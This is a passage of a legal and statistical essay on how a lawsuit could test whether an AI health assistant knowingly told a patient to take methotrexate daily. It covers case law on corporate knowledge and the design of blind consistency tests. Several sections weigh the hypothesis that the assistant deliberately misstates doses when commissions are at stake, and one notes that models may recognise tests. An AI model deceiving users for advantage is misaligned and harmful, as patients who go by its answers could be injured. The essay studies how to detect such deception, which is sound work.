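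The lawyer would gain little by winning this point. The health company surely employs someone who knows that arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly, but nobody there knew that the assistant was telling this user to take it daily. A knowing falsehood requires knowledge of both facts. Showing that one more person or system knew the correct schedule would not show that anyone at the company knew what the assistant was telling the user.

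The Supreme Court relied partly on this distinction in *Sullivan*. The *New York Times* had printed an advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters in Alabama, and some of its details were wrong. Stories in the newspaper's files would have revealed the errors. The Court held that having those stories on file did not show that the *Times* knew the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to have that knowledge. A schedule in a model's weights is stored information in much the same sense as the stories in those files.

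The lawyer can fairly answer that the model both stored the schedule and composed the reply, so the information was much closer to the statement than old newspaper stories were to an advertisement that outsiders had submitted. Courts have barely begun to consider this difference. Adams applied the rule that a guilty state of mind must be "brought home" to the responsible people in an organisation, but noted that little case law explains what that means when the alleged defamer is an AI.

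### Telling the company about the falsehood

Someone who warns the company that a statement is false can directly give it the knowledge it lacked. Starbuck says he complained publicly to Google and its executives in December 2023 and February 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The 22 outputs in his complaint all date from August 14 or later. If the letters described the falsehoods in those outputs and reached people who could have prevented their repetition, that repetition is far better evidence of actual malice than any admission the AI generated.

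Starbuck could still lose if any of these conditions is not met. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they identified. Google argued that a legal department is not responsible for outputs, and that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams answered that running such products is a team effort, that the team might include the lawyers, and that discovery could resolve the remaining questions.

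James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, has also taken this approach in suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. In October, Keene amended his complaint to allege that the overviews still contained false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence, long after he had told Google they were wrong. Keene has yet to prove these allegations.

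In May 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google from repeating certain false claims about two publishing companies. PPC Land reports that the court held Google directly responsible for its AI overviews. The publishers had first sent Google a formal demand to stop, and Google did not correct the claims, according to the security association ASIS. The ruling is not a finding about what Google knew, because German law does not require proof of fault to order a company to stop repeating a falsehood.

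The solar company Wolf River Electric may not need to prove much knowledge either. It sued Google in Minnesota in March 2025 over false claims that the state's attorney general had sued the company. PPC Land reports that the claims led customers to cancel contracts. Google moved the case to federal court that summer, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). Futurism's *Pants on Fire* puts the value of some cancelled contracts at up to $150,000 and says Wolf River is probably not a public figure, so it wouldn't have to show actual malice. Google says it fixed the problem quickly once it found out. If that is true, it is a good defense against a claim that Google knowingly repeated a falsehood, but not against a claim that it should have checked earlier.

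In the methotrexate case, suppose three pharmacists had written to the company a month before the user's conversation, enclosing transcripts in which the assistant told arthritis patients to take the drug daily. The lawyer could then use those letters to prove that the company knew about the error, without having to establish whether the model knew its answer was false.

The company's own tests could have the same effect, depending on the error rate they revealed. If managers had read that the assistant gave the wrong schedule 60% of the time after long chats about daily medicines, they knew that an answer in such a chat would probably be false. If the rate was 5%, each answer was probably true, and a standard based on awareness of probable falsity might excuse them. But a product that answered 100,000 such questions would still give 5,000 patients a dangerous answer. Negligence law can take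 that total into account, because liability depends on whether the precautions were reasonable, not on whether anyone thought a particular answer was false.

The correct answers in the lawyer's other transcripts suggest that the company could have caught the error with little effort, for instance by programming the software to run a separate neutral query about any dose before showing it to a patient.

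### Collective knowledge

Companies often hold information that no single employee has put together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. Federal law required banks to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but the bank didn't report these. The trial judge told the jurors that if different employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit upheld the convictions, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and that a company knows the sum of those parts.

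The bank employees knew different facts that fitted together, whereas the assistant's answers are conflicting versions of a single fact. If the lawyer tried to add up those answers in the same way, combining "weekly" from a thousand conversations with "daily" from one would produce a contradiction.

A better version of the argument would combine the weekly schedule, which the assistant gave in other conversations, with the fact that it told the user "once a day". Together they imply that the statement was false. A person with divided beliefs may fail to draw that inference, and judges have been reluctant to draw it on a company's behalf when the claim requires an intent to deceive.

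*Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), the Seventh Circuit's decision after the Supreme Court sent the case back, explains why. Judge Richard Posner imagined an executive who makes a false public statement because of a junior employee's mistake. Someone else in the company may have the right figure, but the executive was at worst careless and nobody lied. Investors therefore have to look to the state of mind of the people who made or approved the statement, not to everything that anyone in the company knew. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view in 2010, when it refused to let the government prove that a contractor knew its claims were false by pooling what its employees knew.

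Even the bank's conviction required more than pooled knowledge. The jury also had to find that the bank had acted willfully, and the judge allowed jurors to consider whether the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty.

Posner allowed for cases in which the plaintiff can't name the liar. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, we could infer that some well-informed official had approved the announcement, because senior people check announcements of that size. Nobody approves an assistant's individual replies, and OpenAI argued that human review of every reply is not feasible. A falsehood in the company's standing instructions to the assistant, such as a statement that arthritis patients take methotrexate daily, would be different because somebody would have written it and somebody would probably have reviewed it.

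The court in the bank's case pooled employees' knowledge because a company should not benefit from keeping its employees ignorant of one another's work. A developer whose assistant forgets each conversation is not usually trying to do that, since forgetting also protects patients' privacy. The court's reason would fully apply if managers had deliberately kept dosing complaints from the engineers.

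### A functional state of mind or an objective standard

All these approaches depend on what a person knew, so they don't cover harm that nobody at the company foresaw. Some scholars would cover such cases by having the law attribute a state of mind to the system itself. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, shows how a court could do this in criminal law. It defines mental states by their function. Roughly, a system has a purpose if it chooses means to an outcome and adjusts its behavior to keep that outcome likely. The idea has a precedent, since the law already treats companies as having purposes and knowledge.

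A functional test of knowledge would give the lawyer's evidence a direct legal use. An expert could check whether the assistant calculates the number of tablets for a weekly schedule while telling the user to take the drug daily, and whether it steers the user away from the drug label. If it did both reliably, a court could describe it as working to keep the user believing something false, without deciding whether it was conscious.

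Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would drop the inquiry into whether an AI system knew a statement was false. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI programs lack intentions as humans have them, and that the law should seek to influence the people who design, deploy and use the programs. They would judge those people by objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that they intend the foreseeable results of their actions. On their account, the actual malice rule exists so that fear of lawsuits does not silence people who discuss public affairs, and a program has no such fear. They compare a defamatory chatbot to a defectively designed product rather than a reckless journalist.

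This is also their best objection to a functional state of mind, because a court could spend months establishing what the assistant knew, and the answer would not change who should pay or what they should have done. Abbott and Sarch partly agree. They build a case for punishing AI but conclude that punishment isn't justified, because it would require radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people and possibly wider civil liability.

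A defender of functional states can reply that objective standards leave out a difference people care about. An assistant that misstates doses at random and one that misstates them whenever a commission is at stake might injure the same number of patients, and strict liability would treat them alike. Fraud claims also still require scienter. The Supreme Court based the actual malice rule for public figures on the First Amendment, so a state court can't set it aside just because a program wrote the words. Ayres and Balkin's argument about the rule's purpose would succeed only if judges accepted that the rule doesn't apply to such programs at all.

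The objective approach seems better for compensating an injured patient, because the company controls the precautions and the patient's injury is the same whatever the assistant knew. The functional approach is more useful for finding out whether training or instructions have produced a system that misleads people when doing so is advantageous. Such a finding would be a reason to investigate those who built the system.

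The user could still lose under an objective standard. Walters lost on negligence too, and Goldman warns that a leading developer may in effect set the industry standard by which courts judge it. A long run of correct answers in the lawyer's transcripts counts against the company as evidence of knowledge, but in a negligence case the company could use it to show that its product is reliable. The lawyer would then need conversations in which the product fails.

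## Designing a consistency test for a dispute

The lawyer chose which questions to ask the assistant and which transcripts to keep. The company could just as easily assemble a collection that favours its own side. A judge would learn much more from a single test whose design both sides agreed on before anyone saw a result. An expert can build one largely from methods researchers already use on language models.

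### The model and the conversation

The expert first has to establish which version of the system answered the user, including its model, temperature, standing instructions and drug database, because the company may have changed any of these since then without changing the product's name. When Dutta and colleagues reran their saved conversations, they found that even minor technical changes can matter. They also kept results from online services separate from results on their own computers, because an online provider controls revisions to the weights and to the software that formats messages.

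The test should put its questions to the whole product, including any search and memory features. If the product fetched a page about cancer treatment for the user, a test of the model alone would leave that page out and might make the product look more reliable than it was.

Next, the expert rebuilds the disputed context. The user's screenshots show the messages, but only the company's logs show the company's instructions to the system and the documents the software fetched. Companies routinely delete logs, so the lawyer should ask for them at once. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, and Wang (2025), in *Order*, declined to reconsider. Another judge told Anthropic to keep more than 500 million prompts and outputs (Mealey's, *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs,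 Judge Says*, 2026). A patient's request would be much smaller, since it needs to cover only one conversation and everything the software added to it.

If part of the context is missing, such as the page that the software fetched, the expert should run the test with each plausible version of it and report the results separately, because the choice of version could determine the result.

### Hypotheses and analysis before the first run

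Both sides then write down the explanations under test and what each one predicts. In the methotrexate case, the tablet question is about a four-week supply, where 12 tablets fit a weekly schedule and 84 fit a daily one. The predictions for this case might look like this.

| Explanation | Schedule, neutral questions | Schedule, disputed context | Tablet count, disputed context | Schedule, disputed context with irrelevant details changed |
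|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Often wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Unlucky draw | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Blocked retrieval | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Either | Often right again |
| Changed belief | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
| Knowing falsehood | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Often right | Mostly wrong |

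These are tendencies, and the parties may disagree about some of the cells. It is better to argue about them before seeing the results, because afterwards each party can make almost any result fit the explanation it prefers.

The written plan also has to specify the number of runs, how hedged answers will be treated, and the main comparison. If an expert makes 20 independent comparisons where no real difference exists, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dutta and colleagues fixed their final sets of questions before running them and corrected for the number of comparisons.

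### Questions that add no hint

The expert needs perhaps a dozen wordings of the question that don't hint at the answer. "Which day of the week should I take methotrexate?" reveals that the drug is taken weekly, and "Is it dangerous to take methotrexate every day?" strongly suggests that it isn't taken daily. Leaving out "for rheumatoid arthritis" changes the question.

Two pharmacists should check the wordings without seeing the assistant's answers, because someone who knows which wordings produced "once a week" may find reasons to keep those and reject the others. Defects can be common. When two members of Dutta's team reviewed 690 questions and their accompanying material without seeing the models' results, only 457 passed all the checks.

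An expert with access to the model's probabilities can add a numerical check that Kim and colleagues used. For a question Q, a paraphrase V and the correct answer A, they calculate

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

A large positive value means the paraphrase makes the correct answer much more probable. The paraphrase could contain a hint, or it could match the way the model stored the fact, so the value is best used to flag paraphrases for review.

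The user's question differed from the lawyer's in its wording and in the conversation that preceded it. The expert can separate the effects of these differences by asking the user's exact question in a new conversation, and by putting the neutral wordings at the end of copies of the user's conversation. If the user's question produces "once a day" even in a new conversation, the long chat about other medicines was not needed to cause the error. Dutta and colleagues held the final question fixed in their controlled comparison for the same reason.

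### Running and grading

Each answer should come from a new copy of the conversation, with newly generated reasoning. If the expert lets the assistant reason once and then samples 20 answers, all 20 may repeat the same early mistake, as the branching experiment by Smolin and Wilder suggests. The expert should also run the different conditions in random order over the same days. Otherwise, an unannounced software update halfway through could look like an effect of the user's conversation.

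Every run goes into the record, including refusals, error messages and accidental runs. The expert stops at the agreed number of runs, whatever the results, because almost any system will give a correct answer if asked enough times.

The graders see the answers in shuffled order, without the conversations that produced them, and should not know which side wants which result. Because an answer that mentions the user's other medicines could reveal its test condition, an assistant to the expert can first remove everything except the part about methotrexate.

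A grader only records the schedule given in each answer: weekly, daily, something else, or no clear answer. A phrase such as "some people say" counts as no clear answer. Ren and colleagues found that language models were unreliable at directly judging whether two statements agreed, so their grading model only classifies each statement, and an ordinary program compares the classifications. If a language model does the grading here too, people should check a sample by hand, since grading mistakes could make consistent answers appear to differ.

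### Control arms for retrieval failure

The comparison so far could show that the user's conversation makes the assistant say "daily". Control arms, which are extra conditions run in the same way, help explain why.

In one arm, the expert finds other drug facts that the assistant gets right about as often as the methotrexate schedule when asked neutrally, then asks about them at the end of the user's conversation. If the assistant now gets many of them wrong, the conversation is disrupting recall in general. The expert should select the facts with one batch of runs and measure accuracy with another, since facts chosen for a high score in a small sample tend to score lower the second time.

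Some of those facts should concern tablets that patients take twice a day, for which the wrong answer "once a day" would halve sales. If an assistant makes this mistake as readily as the methotrexate one, it is probably defaulting to the most common schedule, even if its instructions mention commissions.

In a second arm, the expert asks about invented facts, such as how often to take Belcovane, a tablet that does not exist. The assistant has no schedule to recall, so its answers show what it says when it doesn't know. If it says "once a day" for Belcovane when asked after the user's conversation, then "once a day" for methotrexate may be the same default. If it says it has never heard of Belcovane but confidently gives a daily schedule for methotrexate, the methotrexate answer is harder to explain as a guess.

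The expert can also put an invented fact in the assistant's instructions, such as that patients take Belcovane every nine days. Suppose the assistant then says "once a day" after a long chat about daily medicines. The expert had supplied the right schedule, so it was available, and nobody had a reason to misstate it. The comparison with methotrexate is imperfect because the assistant read the Belcovane schedule in its context, whereas it probably learned the methotrexate schedule in training.

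In a third arm, the expert keeps the user's conversation but changes details that should not matter, such as the user's name, the order of the other medicines, or the meal mentioned. If changing breakfast to dinner restores the answer "once a week", an accidental cue explains the earlier answer better than a motive does. The new details need to be realistic. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names like "John Doe" because a model may take them as a sign that it is being tested.

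One further arm can vary the incentive, for example by removing the sentence about commissions and leaving everything else alone.

### Cherry-picked prompts

Parties to lawsuits already dispute how their opponents obtained a model's outputs. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and Exhibit J to its complaint showed ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI (2024) answered on its website that the newspaper had either told the model to reproduce text or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". OpenAI's motion to dismiss alleged that the newspaper had made tens of thousands of attempts and used deceptive prompts (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024).

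According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), the newspaper replied that it had entered only the opening words or sentences of its articles. It called OpenAI's accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports. The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone can use a simple prompt and still need many attempts.

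In April 2025 the judge found the publishers' examples, together with their other allegations, sufficient for some of the claims to proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says*, 2025). The argument over prompts continued in March 2026, when OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the newspaper's consultant (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026).

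By September 2026 both sides had experts' measurements. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports them as follows:

| Source of the outputs | Copying found |
|---|---|
| 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
| Over 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 random works | None |
| Over 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 works | 2.3% of their content on average |
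| Over 250 million prompts by publishers' experts, some with non-public models or special settings | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works |

The figures come from a party's brief, and *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that the publishers were still awaiting a ruling. But the publishers' experts also found very low rates in real conversations, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026), a summary of a later OpenAI brief.

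The rows measure different things, so none gives a definitive rate at which ChatGPT copies articles. The forced prompts test what someone can get out of the model, much as the lawyer's neutral questions test whether the weekly schedule is accessible. The conversation logs show what users usually got. A low rate in the logs can mislead, because presumably few of the 20 million conversations involved these articles. If the health company announced 24 wrong schedules in 20 million conversations, the user's lawyer should ask how many of those conversations concerned methotrexate.

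### Disclosing the attempts that failed

In a similar case, music publishers accused Anthropic's Claude of reproducing song lyrics. In December 2025, Judge Susan van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose statistics on their successful and unsuccessful prompts, reasoning that if they were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic could discover the denominator. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) lists the categories she wanted counted, including positive results, disputed results and cases where Claude's safeguards worked. The publishers also had to hand over every prompt and output from work their investigators did after the lawsuit began. These included prompts lawyers had written for the investigators, according to the passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025).

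Courts do not always require this much. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors had to disclose the tests they relied on but could withhold their lawyers' unsuccessful ones. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains that the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case, which American law protects. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) recounts that a magistrate judge had earlier ordered disclosure, noting that nobody could replicate the tests without the exact settings and prompts.

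The lawyer in the methotrexate case might therefore be entitled to keep the failures private. But a rate calculated only from the successes is worthless, so an agreed test should require both sides to give up that protection for every run in it.

Defendants can also be selective about which conversations they produce. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations in its sample of 20 million logs that involved the plaintiffs' works. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order to produce the whole sample, according to the National Law Review (2026).

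### When the developer has retired the model

A company may replace a model before a lawsuit over its answers ends. The Decoder reported that many of the newspaper's examples against OpenAI no longer worked. A company that replaced a model because it gave dangerous answers shouldn't have to keep serving it to patients, but it can keep a private copy of the weights, software and database for testing. The lawyer's first letter should ask the company to preserve that copy as well as the logs.

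If the old model is no longer available, its logs may contain enough data for a comparison. Other patients probably asked the same version about methotrexate, some in short conversations and some at the end of long ones. An expert can grade those answers blind and compare how often they were correct in each group. However, patients weren't randomly assigned to the groups, and those who had long conversations may also have asked about more complicated treatments.

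The expert could instead test a newer version, after checking it against the old one. For example, the expert could rerun 200 logged questions about medicines on the new version and compare its answers with the logged ones. Close agreement, especially on questions the old version got wrong, makes the new version a more credible substitute. If agreement is poor, the new version's answers are weak evidence about the old one. The new version may also have been trained on news reports about the error, so even a perfect score on neutral questions might partly reflect events after the user's conversation.

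Sometimes neither the logs nor the model survives. In their motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI made billions of conversations impossible to search by deleting or compressing them. When the original model is gone, the expert can only report what the surviving version does. The judge decides who is to blame for the lost evidence, but the expert's measurements describe only the version tested, whoever is at fault.

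### The likelihood ratio in the methotrexate case

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence E favors one hypothesis over another:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

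Suppose the assistant's correctness rates fit one of three profiles, and the lawyer has only one correct answer to a neutral question and the false answer the user received. Under the first profile, the assistant is correct 95% of the time on the neutral question and 5% of the time in the user's conversation, so the probability of that pair is 0.95 × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.90. The last column shows what happens if the expert reruns the user's conversation five times.

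| Correct on neutral questions | Correct in the disputed context | Probability of the lawyer's pair | Probability that five reruns are all false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.095 | 0.00001 |

The pair is only 3.3 times as likely under the first profile as under the second, and 9.5 times as likely as under the third. Few conversations reverse an assistant's answer, so the first profile should be uncommon, which makes this evidence even less persuasive. If we initially give the first profile a 1% chance and divide the rest equally between the other two, the pair raises it to only about 5%.

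Five false reruns would then raise it to 74%, and five more to 99%. A few reruns of the right conversation can thus distinguish the first profile from the third, which no number of extra neutral questions can do because both profiles predict exactly the same answers to them.

Small differences need far more data. An expert needs roughly 750 independent answers in each condition to estimate a gap between 60% and 55% with a margin of error of five percentage points. For a gap between 95% and 90%, about 210 per condition would be enough. Courts have already settled comparable questions. According to Midpage, the publishers in the song lyrics case wanted a margin of error of 5%, Anthropic considered 25% sufficient, and the judge chose about 11.3%, with a sample of five million prompts and outputs.

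### Why 240 answers can be worth 36

Suppose the expert asks each of 12 neutral wordings 20 times, for 240 answers. If one wording happens to trigger the weekly schedule, nearly all of its 20 answers will be right, while another wording may fail nearly every time. Because later answers to each wording mostly repeat the first few, the 240 answers contain less information about neutral questions in general than one answer to each of 240 different wordings would.

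Statisticians call this clustering. With k wordings, m answers to each, and a correlation ρ between answers to the same wording, the effective number of independent observations is

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 240 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 36. For a correctness rate of 60%, this increases the margin of error from about 6 percentage points to 16. Someone who treated the 240 answers as independent could easily report a five-point gap as if the data had established it.

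More wordings help much more than more repetitions:

| Wordings | Answers to each | Total answers | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 36 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 40 |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 65 |
| 120 | 2 | 240 | 185 |

The drawback is that somebody has to write and check 120 wordings. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases are enough to sort errors into types, but estimating a rate takes more.

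The expert can estimate the uncertainty without guessing the correlation by resampling whole wordings, much as Dutta and colleagues resampled whole questions for a similar problem. For the assistant, the expert would draw 12 wordings at random from the original 12, allowing repeats and keeping all 20 answers to each, and then recalculate the correctness rate. The expert would repeat this 10,000 times. The spread of the resulting rates indicates the uncertainty, although with so few wordings it tends to be somewhat too small.

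If each exact rerun of the user's conversation is a separate draw from the same input, 240 reruns provide 240 observations of that conversation. But they don't show how the system answers in similar conversations. To test that, the expert needs many altered versions of the conversation, and the answers to each version form a separate cluster.

### What each profile would justify

The 60% and 55% profile shows that the assistant is unreliable about methotrexate wherever someone asks. The user's conversation made little or no difference, and the lawyer's transcripts were the correct answers from a mixed record. This is weak evidence that the assistant knew its statement was false, but a strong start to a negligence case, because a company that had asked the question 20 times would have seen the problem.

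If the assistant gives the right schedule 95% of the time without the user's conversation and 90% of the time with it, the user was probably unlucky. The conversation may have raised the error rate from 5% to 10%, but about half of the false answers would have occurred anyway. A one-in-ten chance of a dangerous dose could still amount to negligence.

The 95% and 5% profile shows a real difference between conditions, so the lawyer can conclude much more from it. The system can access the weekly schedule, chance is a very poor explanation for the user's answer, and something about the user's conversation reliably produces the falsehood.

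The assistant may still not have known its statement was false. The conversation may have kept it from retrieving the weekly schedule, or a misleading document may have led it to accept the daily one. Either could produce the 95% and 5% results as readily as a knowing falsehood, so the likelihood ratio between these explanations is close to 1.

The profile still helps the lawyer somewhat by ruling out other explanations. Suppose we began with a 50% chance of an unlucky draw, 20% for missing information, 15% for blocked retrieval, 10% for a changed belief and 5% for a knowing falsehood. The profile nearly rules out the first two. The other three rise in proportion, to 50% for blocked retrieval, 33% for a changed belief and 17% for a knowing falsehood. The probability of a knowing falsehood has more than tripled, but blocked retrieval is still three times as likely.

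The answer to the tablet question could change the probabilities further. Suppose the assistant calculates 12 tablets in the disputed context, and we judge that result to have a 60% chance after a knowing falsehood, 50% after blocked retrieval and 5% after a changed belief. The first figure is not higher because a careful liar might answer 84 to stay consistent with the falsehood. The probability of a changed belief then falls to about 5%, while blocked retrieval is at 68% and a knowing falsehood at 27%. These numbers are invented, and a different expert would choose others. But a correct tablet calculation does little to distinguish blocked retrieval from a knowing falsehood if both make it about equally likely.

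The control arms separate those two better. If the assistant also says "once a day" for Belcovane and for tablets that patients take twice a day, blocked retrieval becomes much more likely. If it makes no such errors, and changing irrelevant details doesn't affect its answer, accidental cues become a poor explanation. Even then, a misleading document or a habit learned in training might explain the answer.

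### Wording for the expert's conclusion

An expert should avoid writing that the results are "consistent with" knowledge. They are also consistent with blocked retrieval, and a jury may hear the phrase as an endorsement. A better report gives the rates, states which explanations they exclude and names those that remain. For the first profile, before any results from the control arms, it could read:

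> I tested the version of the assistant that answered the user, with the same instructions, documents and settings. In 240 reruns of the user's conversation, it gave the correct weekly schedule 12 times (5%; 95% confidence interval about 3% to 9%). I also asked 12 neutral questions 20 times each, and it gave the correct schedule in 228 of 240 answers (95%; interval about 83% to 99%, allowing for similar answers to the same wording). Two graders who did not know the source of each answer classified all 480, and I have disclosed every run. The assistant could give the correct schedule when asked neutrally, and random variation alone is very unlikely to explain its false answer to the user. Something in the user's conversation greatly reduced the rate of correct answers. These rates do not show whether the assistant internally represented its answer as false, had come to treat the daily schedule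 as correct, or failed to retrieve the weekly one, so I give no opinion based on these results about whether it knew its answer was false.

For the 60% and 55% profile, the second paragraph would read: "The assistant often gave a wrong schedule in both conditions, and I found no reliable difference between them." For the 95% and 90% profile, it would read: "The assistant usually gave the correct schedule in the user's own conversation, so the false answer was unusual there."
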